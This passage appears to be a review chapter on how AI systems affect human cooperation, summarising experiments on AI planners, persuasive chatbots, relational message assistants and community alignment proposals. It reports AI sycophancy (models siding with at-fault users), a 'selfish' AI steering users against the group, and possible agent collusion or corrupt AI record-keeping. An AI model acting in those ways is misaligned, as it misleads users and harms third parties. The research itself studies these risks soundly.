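A trader with an unpaid judgment loses all future honest trades, each worth 0.75 after the fee. If each trade counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, those trades are worth 6.75 today, so a cheat would rather pay the 4 in damages than lose them. Victims therefore have a reason to appeal, because they can expect to be paid. Cheating then earns 3 but leads to 4 in damages, which is worse than earning 1 from an honest trade. If damages were below 2, cheating would still be more profitable than trading honestly. If they were above 6.75, cheats would leave the market instead of paying, and victims would stop appealing.

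The fee solves a version of the second-order free-rider problem. Checking a partner's record helps everyone by deterring cheats, so each trader would rather leave it to others. But traders who don't check cannot appeal to the judge, and their partners would cheat them. The fee also gives the judge an income when there are no disputes. In the model nobody ends up cheating, so the fee is the only running cost.

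Traders need only one fact about a partner, and everyone who asks gets the same answer. They don't need to know the partner's whole history or whether the partner's earlier refusals were justified. A cheat can regain good standing by paying. An AI could keep and search such a record at very little cost, but the model assumes that the judge always finds out who cheated, which is the hard part of most disputes.

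The judge's honesty also matters. A judge could threaten to falsely report that a trader has an unpaid judgment unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that this threat can fail if traders expect that paying once leads to further demands. They then refuse to pay and skip the query, so the judge loses the fee. It seems harder to stop a judge from selling a clean record to a trader who owes damages, because both gain. A company that ran an AI record-keeper would face the same temptation.

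The Champagne fairs, the centre of European trade in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries, partly inspired the model. However, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) found that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. Milgrom and colleagues also note that the fairs controlled entry and locked up merchants caught cheating. The model explains how an intermediary that cannot use force could sustain honesty, but the fairs are poor evidence that this happened there.

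### Recommending whom to connect with

Better evidence comes from experiments in which an AI organised a group of real people. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), 16 players formed a network and played 15 rounds for money. In each round a player either cooperated with all their neighbours, giving up 0.05 to provide each with 0.10, or with none. The AI, called a social planner, then recommended links between players to make or break, and the players could accept or decline.

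The planner learned by trial and error in up to 50 million simulated rounds with bots that imitated earlier human players. The researchers then compared it with three simpler approaches in new groups of people.

| Recommendations | Cooperation in the final round |
|---|---|
| None, so links never changed | 42.8% |
| Random changes | 57.0% |
| Separate cooperators from defectors | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 77.7% |

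Groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5 percent, so the trained planner was the only one of the four that raised cooperation rather than only slowing its decline.

It did so without excluding defectors. The planner almost always recommended linking two cooperators and breaking any link between two defectors. Early in the game it also linked many defectors to cooperators, and later it broke more of those links. By round 10 a typical defector had a few neighbours, nearly all cooperators, while a typical cooperator had many neighbours of both kinds.

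This approach differs from that of the AI agents that shun defectors, and it can't have worked by making defection unprofitable. A defector with four cooperative neighbours earns 0.40 a round. A cooperator with eight cooperative neighbours earns the same, after receiving 0.80 and giving up 0.40. In the experiment, defectors' average earnings never fell below those of cooperators. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness and a tendency to conform led people to cooperate anyway, but they did not test either explanation.

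Three further experiments support the idea that the conciliatory policy was responsible. A simple rule that copied this policy worked about as well as the trained planner. It recommended breaking links between cooperators and defectors 4.8 percent of the time in the first round and 72.2 percent in the last. Cooperation fell under a planner that produced similar numbers of links but ignored how people behaved, and fell steeply under one that linked as many people as possible.

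### Allocating a shared resource

A planner has more power when it controls what people receive. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave a planner control of a common pool of 200 units. In each round it divided units among four players, who could keep them as earnings or return some to the pool. Returned units grew by 40 percent, but the pool could not exceed 200. If the pool ran out, the game ended.

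The researchers first tried three fixed rules, each with 40 groups. Equal shares rewarded free riders, and only 5 percent of games lasted the full 40 rounds. When shares were proportional to what each player had last returned, 60 percent of games lasted, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing received nothing, and then had nothing to return, so one selfish choice led to permanent exclusion. When the planner divided half of the pool equally and half proportionally, 30 percent of games lasted.

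Under the trained planner, 65 percent of games lasted, and more than half of those kept all four players. Total earnings were about 150 percent higher than under the proportional rule. Earnings were also more equal, with a Gini coefficient (0 when everyone has the same, 1 when one person has everything) of just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

When players returned too little, the planner typically cut them off for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and more equal when the pool was full. Koster and colleagues reduced this to a formula that people could follow. With R units in the pool, the planner divides a fraction w of them equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned, where w = (R/200)²². The large exponent makes the rule almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. At 180 units,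 10 percent is divided equally. At 190 the figure is 32 percent, and at 200 everyone gets the same amount.

In a direct comparison, players earned about as much under this formula as under the trained planner, and their earnings were more equal. Players later earned somewhat more under a retrained planner than under the formula, but their earnings were again less equal. They preferred the formula to the retrained planner and found it fairer and easier to understand. The instructions may partly explain this preference, because they described how the formula worked but gave only the trained planner's goal.

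In both studies, a simple rule captured most of what the AI had learned. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) likewise turned a trained planner's policy for resources shared across a network into readable rules, but tested the policy only in simulation. If this holds more widely, AI may be most useful for discovering rules that a community can inspect and apply itself.

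The two planners also had advantages that would be hard to reproduce outside an experiment. They saw every player's choices without error. Their designers had also trained them to raise the group's earnings (McKee and colleagues' planner was also trained to improve the quality of the recommendations), whereas an employer or a platform might train a planner for its own profit.

### Persuading people one at a time

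An AI can also try to change what people want to do. Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* with 1,283 people, most of them in groups of five. In each of five rounds, players received 10 tokens and chose how many to contribute towards preventing a flood. Each group needed to contribute an average of 6 tokens per player. If it fell short, there was an 80 percent chance that everyone lost the tokens they had kept that round.

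Some players just chose how much to contribute. Others made a pledge, then read a fixed message or chatted with an AI for at least 30 seconds before making a final choice. The AI encouraged either higher or lower contributions. In the personalised versions, it adapted its arguments to the player's answers to a questionnaire about sharing. For example, it might appeal to a cooperative player's duty to the group, and describe contributing as insurance to a player more concerned with their own earnings.

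| Influence on players | Targets met, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed message | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative AI | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative AI, personalised | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish AI | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| Selfish AI, personalised | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The cooperative AI had its clearest effect in the first round, especially when personalised, and the effect then faded even though the chats continued. The selfish AI reduced contributions throughout the game and left its own users worse off. If everyone in a group had given exactly 6 tokens, each player would have earned $1.00. Players with the personalised selfish AI earned less than half of that.

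The design may have exaggerated the difference between the effects of the selfish and cooperative AIs. Players without AI already gave slightly more than 6 tokens on average, so the cooperative AI had little room to raise contributions. The selfish AI also suggested larger changes, typically a cut of two or three tokens, whereas the cooperative AI usually suggested adding one. Even so, the results are a reason for concern about assistants that help each user keep more. Each piece of advice might look sensible to the person receiving it, but the group misses the target if everyone follows it.

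### What central enforcement does to people's own punishing

Planners and merchant judges take over work that people would otherwise do themselves, such as deciding whom to exclude and for how long. People could lose the habit of enforcing norms, or they could learn from a well-run system that cheating is wrong and become more willing to object to it. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand (2017) tested how enforcement from above affects how people behave afterwards.

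In their experiment, 516 Americans played ten rounds of a public goods game in groups of three. Each player had 140 points a round and could contribute any number of them to a fund, which grew by 20 or 50 percent before the group split it equally. Some groups had no enforcement. In the others, each player had a 5 to 20 percent chance of being inspected every round, and an inspected player was fined 1.5 points for every point they had held back.

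Inspections raised average contributions from 46 to 83 percent of the maximum, and a 5 percent chance of inspection worked as well as a 20 percent chance. The fines alone can't account for this, because even at 20 percent, holding back a point led to an average fine of 0.3 points but saved at least 0.5.

Afterwards, with no inspections, everyone decided how much money to share with a stranger and how much to spend on fining a stranger who had taken money from someone else. People who had played under inspection gave away 32.4 percent of their money, compared with 25.3 percent for the rest. They spent 28.4 percent on fining, compared with 25.6 percent for the rest, but this difference could be due to chance.

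The order of the two decisions complicates this. The inspections clearly increased giving and punishment only among people who decided how much to give before deciding whether to punish. This suggests that any effect on punishment came through generosity.

Similarly, in a survey by the same researchers, Americans with more confidence in the police and courts gave slightly more to strangers but were no more likely to punish selfishness. Stagnaro and colleagues explain both results by habit. Enforcement makes it sensible to contribute, and people carry the habit into new situations, but it gives them no practice at punishing. If people had instead learned a norm against selfishness, they should also have punished more.

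These findings are somewhat reassuring because central enforcement did not make people less willing to punish. But the groups without inspections had no way to punish one another either, so nobody gave up enforcement that they had been doing themselves. To test the effect of giving it up, an experiment would have to let people punish one another, transfer that role to a central system, and then return it to them.

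No study seems to have done this with an AI enforcer, but there is evidence on narrower questions, such as whether people would accept rules from an AI at all. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) showed 977 Americans 20 coins worth 10 cents each, which disappeared one per second. Participants could stop the loss at any time, but the rule was to wait for a signal, and waiting lost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Of the participants who believed ChatGPT had set the rule, 64.3 percent obeyed, compared with 63.9 percent of those who believed another participant had. The human was an anonymous stranger, so the result does not show that people would respect an AI as much as a court or a manager.

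AI that enforces a norm may do more good than AI that sets an example. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models people who propose how to split a sum and receivers who accept or reject the offer. In the simulations, AIs that rejected unfair offers spread fairness much more effectively than AIs that always made fair ones. But when the simulated people paid close attention to earnings, spreading fairness took about 58 such AIs alongside 100 human receivers. The model also doesn't test whether real people would keep rejecting unfair offers themselves.

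### Cooperation after the system is gone

None of the experiments with planners or persuasive AI tested what happened after the AI stopped. McKee and colleagues' planner made recommendations throughout the game, and the AIs in the flood game talked to players in every round. Koster and colleagues had some groups play three games in a row. Earnings rose from game to game under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional rule. That suggests people respond better to such a system as they get used to it, but the planner was still in use in the third game.

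Experiments with ordinary incentives suggest that some cooperation can continue after the incentives end. In Stagnaro and colleagues' study, the extra giving took place without inspections and with new partners. They also describe an experiment by Nakashima, Halali and Halevy in which observers could reward cooperators and penalise defectors only in the first half of a game, and the extra cooperation carried over into the second half. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, found that fines produced the highest contributions while they were in force, but rewards had a much stronger effect after both had ended.

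Incentives can also weaken the motives they replace. In a case that Stagnaro and colleagues cite, an Israeli daycare centre began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents came late, apparently because they now saw the extra time as something they were paying for. Similarly, drivers who lost automatic steering showed no measurable return to giving way.

How much cooperation survives without the AI may depend on what the AI did. In the merchant model, cooperation would end once the judge stopped keeping records, because traders who know nothing about one another would have no reason to be honest. A planner that recommends links would leave its network in place, but cooperation fell sharply in the groups whose links never changed, so the network might not protect cooperation for long. The formula for sharing a common pool is more likely to last, because players who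 understood it could keep applying it themselves, as long as they tracked who had returned what and agreed to let someone hold the pool.

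## Assistants that serve one user compared with assistants that serve a conversation

The merchant judges and AI planners served a whole group, but most people use an assistant that works for them alone. When it helps them write to someone else, it can fit the message to their own views and interests, which is called individual assistance. It can also take the reader into account, which is called relational assistance.

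Hirokazu Shirado's group at Carnegie Mellon University, which ran the driving experiments, has compared the two kinds of assistant. The lecture slides *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (Shirado, 2025) present relational assistance as a response to the results with automatic steering. Shirado uses "AI-powered individualism" to mean technology that lets people get by without being willing to coordinate, and proposes designing AI around the relationships between people instead.

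### Suggested messages before a prisoner's dilemma

In *Relational AI* (2025), Claggett, Kraut and Shirado tested the idea with 482 people. They surveyed participants about their views and paired each with someone who held similar or opposing ones. The pairs chatted by text and then played a prisoner's dilemma.

Some participants wrote without help, while others saw messages suggested by GPT-4. For personalised suggestions, the researchers gave the model the user's survey answers, and it matched the user's views and way of talking. For relational suggestions, they used both partners' answers to tell the model whether the two agreed, and it adapted its style accordingly.

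Like-minded partners normally cooperate more than opposed ones. Personalised suggestions widened this gap, though this may have been because like-minded partners cooperated more, rather than because opposed partners cooperated less. Relational suggestions raised cooperation between opposed partners to the level of like-minded ones. According to Shirado, these suggestions changed how people spoke rather than what they said.

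The suggestions did not change the payoffs, so any effect had to come from how the partners felt about each other or what they expected. In Shirado's slides, a pair counts as a success only if both partners cooperated, which makes the measure sensitive to small changes in how often each person cooperates. If each person independently cooperates 70 percent of the time, both cooperate in 49 percent of pairs, but if each cooperates 60 percent of the time, both do so in only 36 percent.

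When both partners cooperate, neither has misplaced their trust. But someone who plans not to cooperate could use the same friendly suggestions to win a partner's trust, and an AI's wording is weaker evidence of the sender's goodwill than the sender's own.

### Suggested messages when people can change groups

Outside an experiment, people who disagree can often avoid each other. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, therefore let participants choose whom to talk to. The main experiment had 557 participants in the United States, in 60 online sessions of about nine people each. Participants started each session in groups of up to four.

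Participants first rated their agreement with seven political statements on a seven-point scale. The people in each session then discussed the topic that divided them most. They talked for four three-minute rounds, and after each round they had a minute to stay in their group, switch to another or start a new one. They could read the other groups' conversations but could not see anyone's survey answers.

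A third of the sessions had no AI help. In the rest, GPT-4o suggested messages that participants could send with a click, edit or ignore. For individual assistance, the model had instructions to reinforce the user's stance "even if it is divisive" and to press it "firmly rather than seeking compromise". For relational assistance, it had instructions to keep to the user's viewpoint while acknowledging what others had said, finding common ground or using a cooperative tone.

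The table shows the average change per round, calculated from the researchers' estimates. Clustering by opinion runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means people mix regardless of their views.

| Change per round | No help | Individual | Relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering by opinion | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.04 |
| Conversation partners per person | +0.36 | +0.54 | +0.33 |
| Difference of opinion within groups | −0.03 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
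| Difference of opinion between groups | +0.11 | +0.29 | +0.05 |
| Messages per group | −1.3 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

Relational assistance reduced clustering. It also seemed to make the groups themselves more mixed, but that difference could be due to chance. Individual assistance led people to send more messages, though some of the increase may reflect larger groups.

The researchers had expected individual assistance to drive people apart, but the evidence is mixed. Clustering was no worse than without AI, yet the average opinions of different groups moved apart nearly three times as fast. Both can happen if a few like-minded people leave a large, mixed group to form their own. The two groups' average opinions then differ a lot, but most people are still in a mixed group.

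### How small changes in wording add up

The economist Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that a few departures can segregate a whole population. Suppose two chat rooms each contain two supporters and two opponents of some policy. One supporter gets annoyed and moves from the first room to the second. The supporter left behind is now outnumbered two to one and follows. The second room now has four supporters and two opponents, so the opponents have a reason to move to the first. The two sides end up completely separated, although nobody wanted that.

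Friendlier wording can stop this at the first step by making people less likely to leave. If each of the eight people has a 10 percent chance of leaving at each break, the chance that nobody moves during three breaks is 8 percent. If the chance of leaving falls to 5 percent, the chance that nobody moves rises to 29 percent. But fewer departures cannot explain the whole result. Clustering fell with relational assistance, and people rarely changed their opinions, so some of those who moved must have made the groups more mixed.

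Huq and colleagues found that more messages in one round predicted a more clustered group structure in the next, but less so when the messages were positive. Individual assistance increased the number of messages more than relational assistance did, but relational assistance improved their tone much more, raising it in group conversations by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Even the messages people wrote without using the suggestions became more positive.

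The link was weak for any one person. Among people who stayed in their group, a one-point rise in tone was associated with a change of 0.066n − 0.357 in the distance between their opinion and the rest of the group's in the next round, where n is the number of messages they sent. This change is positive only for people who sent six or more messages, which is slightly more than the average member sent. For someone who sent ten, a rise of 0.14 in tone was associated with an extra 0.04 points of distance on the seven-point scale. About 60 percent of any distance carried over to the following round, so repeated effects would accumulate, but to less than 0.1 points after three rounds.

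These are also only correlations, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of assistance, not the tone. People may write warmly because they are already in a friendly group.

In a further test in May 2026, the researchers told people directly to use the relational strategy, without AI suggestions, and found no detectable effect on clustering. Huq and colleagues conclude that the AI helped people do something they find hard to do alone during an argument. That is plausible, but the test could have missed a modest effect, since it brought the total to only 80 sessions and took place nine months after the main experiment.

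### Friendliness and candour

Software scores tone by rating the emotional content of the words, so a message about caring for everyone scores well even if it has little substance. A positive tone therefore does not show that people understood each other better.

The suggestions sometimes changed the substance too, despite Shirado's summary of the earlier experiment. Huq and colleagues give examples for a user who opposed stricter immigration rules and was talking to people who wanted them. The individual suggestion attacked "fear-driven narratives". The relational one began by agreeing that children's safety was key and only then said that migrants could enrich the community. A tactful person might well write that, but it concedes a point the user may not have wanted to concede. Participants seldom edited the suggestions before sending them.

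An assistant that always looks for common ground could also weaken norm enforcement by toning down a complaint that the other person deserves. This problem did not arise in the political discussions, because disagreeing about immigration is not an offence against the group.

The comparison may also exaggerate the difference between real products. Few people would ask their assistant to be divisive and avoid compromise, so an ordinary personal assistant might fall somewhere between the two prompts. The conversations lasted minutes and were between strangers, whereas colleagues or neighbours share a history and may notice when someone suddenly sounds different. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and newer ones could probably follow either prompt more skilfully, which might strengthen both effects.

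An experiment with a newer model, GPT-5, suggests that AI can help a group talk without smoothing over its differences. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and what each knew pointed to a different candidate, so they had to share it to find the right one. In some groups, each member had a private AI facilitator. In others, a single facilitator wrote to everyone. The shared facilitator, which did not know the right answer, summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly.

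All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups without AI and in 26 of 46 with either kind of facilitator. Groups with the shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, and their difference from the groups without AI could be due to chance.

The private facilitators did as well as the shared one, but they did not favor one member over another. Every member earned a bonus if the group picked the best candidate, so their interests were aligned. The result suggests that an assistant can talk to one person and still serve the group, provided that it works toward the group's goal.

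### Flattering advice and conflict repair

An assistant that hears only one side of a quarrel can simply approve of whatever its user did. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models approved of users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average.

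Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such advice affects people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The table shows ratings after flattering advice minus ratings after critical advice, with each rating given on a scale from 1 to 7.

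| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying its supposed source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the conflict meant, for example, apologising or changing one's own behaviour. The results were the same whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and whether participants thought it came from a person or an AI. A flattering friend could therefore do the same damage, although friends seem to flatter less often than the models did.

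Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received critical advice, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received flattering advice. This may be because flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which is the information that relational assistance adds.

Fewer apologies make it harder for direct reciprocity to recover from a mistake, and the effect could be larger when both sides consult an assistant. Suppose both people in a quarrel are partly at fault, and each apologises at the rates above, independently of the other. The chance that neither apologises is about 6 percent with critical advisers and 25 percent with flattering ones.

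Cheng and colleagues compared approving advice only with disapproving advice, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without any advice. In the live chats, participants brought their own conflicts, and some of them may have been in the right. The effect on willingness to repair was also smallest there. Apart from the letters, the results show only what people said they would do when asked right after a single conversation.

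### Which assistant people choose

Participants rated flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality than critical ones, even though the flattering replies made them less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering source more, and in the live chats they were 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that varied the supposed source of the advice, flattery had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

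People's use of the message suggestions is consistent with the same conclusion. In the group discussions, they used relational suggestions less often than individual ones, though nobody had told them to prefer either. They may have found the individual suggestions closer to what they wanted to say, or just quicker to approve.

However, people do not always prefer an assistant of their own. In the hiring task, participants with a shared facilitator rated it more usable than participants with private facilitators rated theirs. The two results are compatible because someone in a quarrel gains reassurance from having an assistant on their side, whereas members of a hiring group gained nothing from it.

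This gives developers a reason to build the assistant that does more harm in a quarrel. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, and the other person in the quarrel doesn't get to rate the advice. Users may also lose out if they stay estranged from a friend, much as players who listened to a selfish AI in the flood game earned less. But that loss comes later, and they may never connect it with the advice. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market pressure will correct this. They suggest that regulators require sycophancy tests before a model's release, and that developers judge advice by its longer-term social effects as well as by user satisfaction.

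## Proposals to align AI with communities

An assistant can do harm even when it makes no mistakes and doesn't flatter its user. Suppose ten people fish the same lake and each asks an assistant how much to catch. An extra tonne earns the user 1 this year but reduces later catches by 2, a loss all ten share equally. The user bears only 0.2 of that loss, so an assistant that serves this user alone will recommend the extra tonne. If all ten follow that advice, each gains 1 but loses 2, which leaves everyone worse off.

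*Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026), which describes a project by the psychologists Sydney Levine and Michael Muthukrishna, compares such failures to traffic jams and bank runs, which can also happen when everyone acts in good faith. It also warns that agents able to bargain with each other could collude. The ten assistants might agree to protect the lake, but they might also agree to keep fish scarce so that buyers pay more.

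Community alignment means designing AI to respect and help maintain a group's shared norms, not only to follow the user's wishes. Proposals differ on how an AI should learn the norms and what it should do when someone breaks them.

### Reading a community's norms

In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that norms are a pattern that a community keeps producing through its conversations, courts and penalties. The pattern can change quickly, as it did with mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic. Hadfield therefore objects to two common alignment methods. One trains a model on people's choices between possible answers, and the other trains it to follow written principles, often called a constitution. Both treat norms as content that developers can collect and put into a model.

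Hadfield therefore wants AI to have normative competence, the general ability to work out what a community accepts and to predict how its judgements will develop. People who join an unfamiliar community can do this without a list of local rules. She gives the example of a worker paid for each box carried across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't cover vases, because the worker can imagine how the employer and others would react to a broken one. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes may knock the vase over.

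To behave like the worker, an AI would have to notice when people penalise something, identify the action that prompted the penalty, and predict how people would respond to its own next action. The penalty may be as mild as a complaint or a customer who doesn't come back. Hadfield's laboratory is testing whether language-model agents that pay special attention to punishment learn a group's rules better. The tests include "silly rules", arbitrary customs that a newcomer could not guess from what the group needs.

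An agent that predicts penalties well can also predict which offences nobody will notice. It therefore needs normative compliance, meaning that it follows the community's rules even when it could get away with breaking them. Researchers could measure competence by how close an agent's results come to those of an agent that already knew the norms. They could measure compliance by counting all the punishable acts an agent commits, including those nobody catches.

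The most demanding part of the proposal is that agents should also help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with cheats. If they don't, replacing human partners with AI would remove some of the refusals that deter cheating.

### Choosing a supplier

A fixed list of norms would leave many decisions unsettled for a retailer's agent that chooses suppliers, because small differences in the facts can determine whether a choice is proper.

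| Situation | What the agent must find out | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier with a small-claims judgment against the retailer wants payment before delivering again | Whether the judgment is valid and unpaid | A public register of court orders |
| An official urges the retailer to drop a supplier | Whether the supplier broke labour law or only opposed the official's re-election | A court for the first, and a rule agreed among retailers for the second |
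| A supplier's salesperson insults a racial group or a political party | Whether the community sees this as grounds for refusing to deal | A jury of ordinary people |
| A late supplier offers either a lower price or a false report about the retailer's competitor | Whether the offer is normal bargaining or fraud | Existing law |

Insults are the hardest case because communities may disagree about which ones should affect business. One community might expect businesses to refuse a supplier who tolerates racist remarks but to ignore remarks about political parties. Another might consider all such opinions irrelevant to trade, and a third might object to any personal attack. An agent that decided by counting complaints would follow whoever complained most.

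Hadfield proposes new digital institutions that agents could consult in unclear cases, including panels of citizens. In one version, a panel would write general standards and judge example cases. An agent that met an unclear case could then query the panel, or a model trained to predict the panel's verdicts. The panel would keep judging real cases to check the model's predictions. Panel members would be chosen through public procedures, as jurors are, so that AI developers could not pick people who agreed with them.

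A trade association could set up such a panel for retailers that wanted to join, and a state could require agents to consult one on legal questions. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large scale. A mistake in a predicted verdict would also reach every agent that asked for it, as with any shared judge.

### Norms for different roles

Norms also depend on the relationship between the people involved. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (Reinecke, Earp and colleagues, 2025) describes relationships by how much people expect them to serve four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Care means meeting someone's needs without expecting anything back, transaction means keeping the exchange of benefits fair, and hierarchy means one person has authority over the other.

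In earlier research, Americans expected strong care between siblings, with little transaction or hierarchy and no mating. They expected less care between a boss and an employee, but more transaction and hierarchy. These expectations predicted people's moral judgements better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did. For example, people thought it worse to refuse a reasonable order in relationships with strong hierarchy, and worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in relationships with strong care.

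Reinecke and colleagues propose testing whether people hold an AI tutor, companion or supervisor to the same norms as a human in that role. The norms may not fully carry over. On most current theories an AI has no needs, so it is unclear what caring for one would mean, and the company that runs the AI is a third party to every exchange. The proposal describes surveys that would answer these questions but reports no results for AI.

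Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that people who compare a model's answers mostly judge whether an answer is good of its kind, such as good legal advice. Training on those comparisons therefore aligns the model with the standards of a context rather than each user's own preferences.

Role norms could make an AI's duties to other people more precise. A negotiating agent could keep its client's lowest acceptable price secret, but a mediator should not favour either side, and a tutor should not write a pupil's essay even if the pupil asks. But surveys about what users and AI owe each other could miss harm to outsiders, because a user may be happy with an adviser that always takes the user's side in quarrels.

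### Assistants that slow down change

An assistant that learns its user's values might also keep the user from changing them. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this risk with a mathematical model in which the values that would serve a person best keep changing as society does. At each step, the person learns from experience and closes a fraction w of the gap between their values and these ideal ones. The assistant updates its estimate of the person's values by closing a fraction λ of the gap between that estimate and their current values. Because the estimate is always somewhat out of date, using the assistant pulls the person back towards their old values by a fraction α of the gap.

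If the ideal values move at a steady pace, and friends and chance have no effect, the person ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind. With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, someone the assistant does not influence (α = 0) ends up 20 steps behind. The lag is 40 steps at the default α of 0.1 and 120 steps at an α of 0.5.

The assistant's estimate is always 10 steps behind the person, whatever α is. People in the model base their use of the assistant on how well it matches their values, so they see only this small gap. They keep relying on it even if they and the assistant are both more than 100 steps behind the rest of society. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape because it hides the mismatch. Under the paper's formula, a mismatch that would cut use of the assistant to 29 percent would cut it only to 78 percent if flattery made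 people discount the mismatch by 80 percent.

The lag can also slow changes in society's norms. In one version of the model, the ideal values respond to what people currently believe. If they respond to people's beliefs as strongly as people learn from them, norms change at half the pace that outside conditions would otherwise produce. With assistants at the default settings, the figure is one third.

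Small groups can also lose their distinct values. Suppose two people's ideal values are +1 and −1, and they influence each other as strongly as they learn from experience. They settle at +1/3 and −1/3, which suits neither of them. Assistants do not cause this, because their influence disappears once values stop changing. But when the researchers gave every assistant a fixed set of values chosen by its developer, subcultures became more alike even without social pressure. This is a reason not to write one version of a community's norms into every assistant.

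The paper proposes adaptive alignment, in which the assistant responds to a user falling behind by reducing its influence and updating its estimate faster. A real assistant could not observe the ideal values directly, so it would need some other sign that the user had fallen behind. The model also assumes that social change is for the better. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that attachment to older values could protect people if, for example, a society began to abandon human rights. All the results come from equations and simulated people.

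### Agents that police each other

Agents might also keep one another aligned. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tested this in a simulated economy of 100 AI-run farms. Half grow barley and half grow hops, and a barley farm and a hops farm must agree to trade before either can make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Each round, 40 farms close. Farms that have invested more are more likely to take over the vacant places and install their own written principles there, so generosity to humans puts a farm at a disadvantage.

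An OpenAI language model, gpt-6-luna, made the farms' decisions and revised their principles after each round. All the farms in a simulation started with the same principles:

- Altruists gave at least half of their beer to humans and traded with anyone.
- Enforcers gave as much, but refused to trade with farms that did not promise at least 40 percent.
- Norm enforcers also refused farms that were not selective about their own partners.
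- Pragmatic enforcers gave less to humans when a trading partner was selfish, and relaxed their trading rules when average giving fell below 40 percent.

The table shows averages over ten runs of 100 rounds.

| Starting principles | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
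| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Enforcement delayed the loss of generosity but did not prevent it. By the last 20 rounds, farms in the first three groups gave about 6 percent of their beer to humans. Pragmatic enforcers gave a larger share than the others throughout, but that share also declined. Norm enforcers gave a larger share than plain enforcers but hardly more beer, because they turned down so many trades.

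Chassang uses evolutionary game theory to explain why simple enforcement fails. If nobody checks whether farms enforce the rule, a farm can stop enforcing it without losing anything, which is a form of the second-order free-rider problem. Norm enforcers solve this by shunning farms that don't enforce, so a few selfish farms find almost nobody to trade with. But if enforcers give away half of their beer and each kind trades only with its own, selfish farms grow faster once they make up more than a third of all farms. In the mathematical model, pragmatic enforcers avoid this disadvantage by acting selfishly until they are the majority. They still declined in the simulation, perhaps because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it.

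The farms could read each other's principles, but real agents might hide or misstate theirs. The method also needs many independent producers, because a farm that could make beer alone would have no reason to fear a refusal to trade. Pragmatic enforcement is also troubling because it means agents treat humans worse when other agents do.

### Letting people bargain instead

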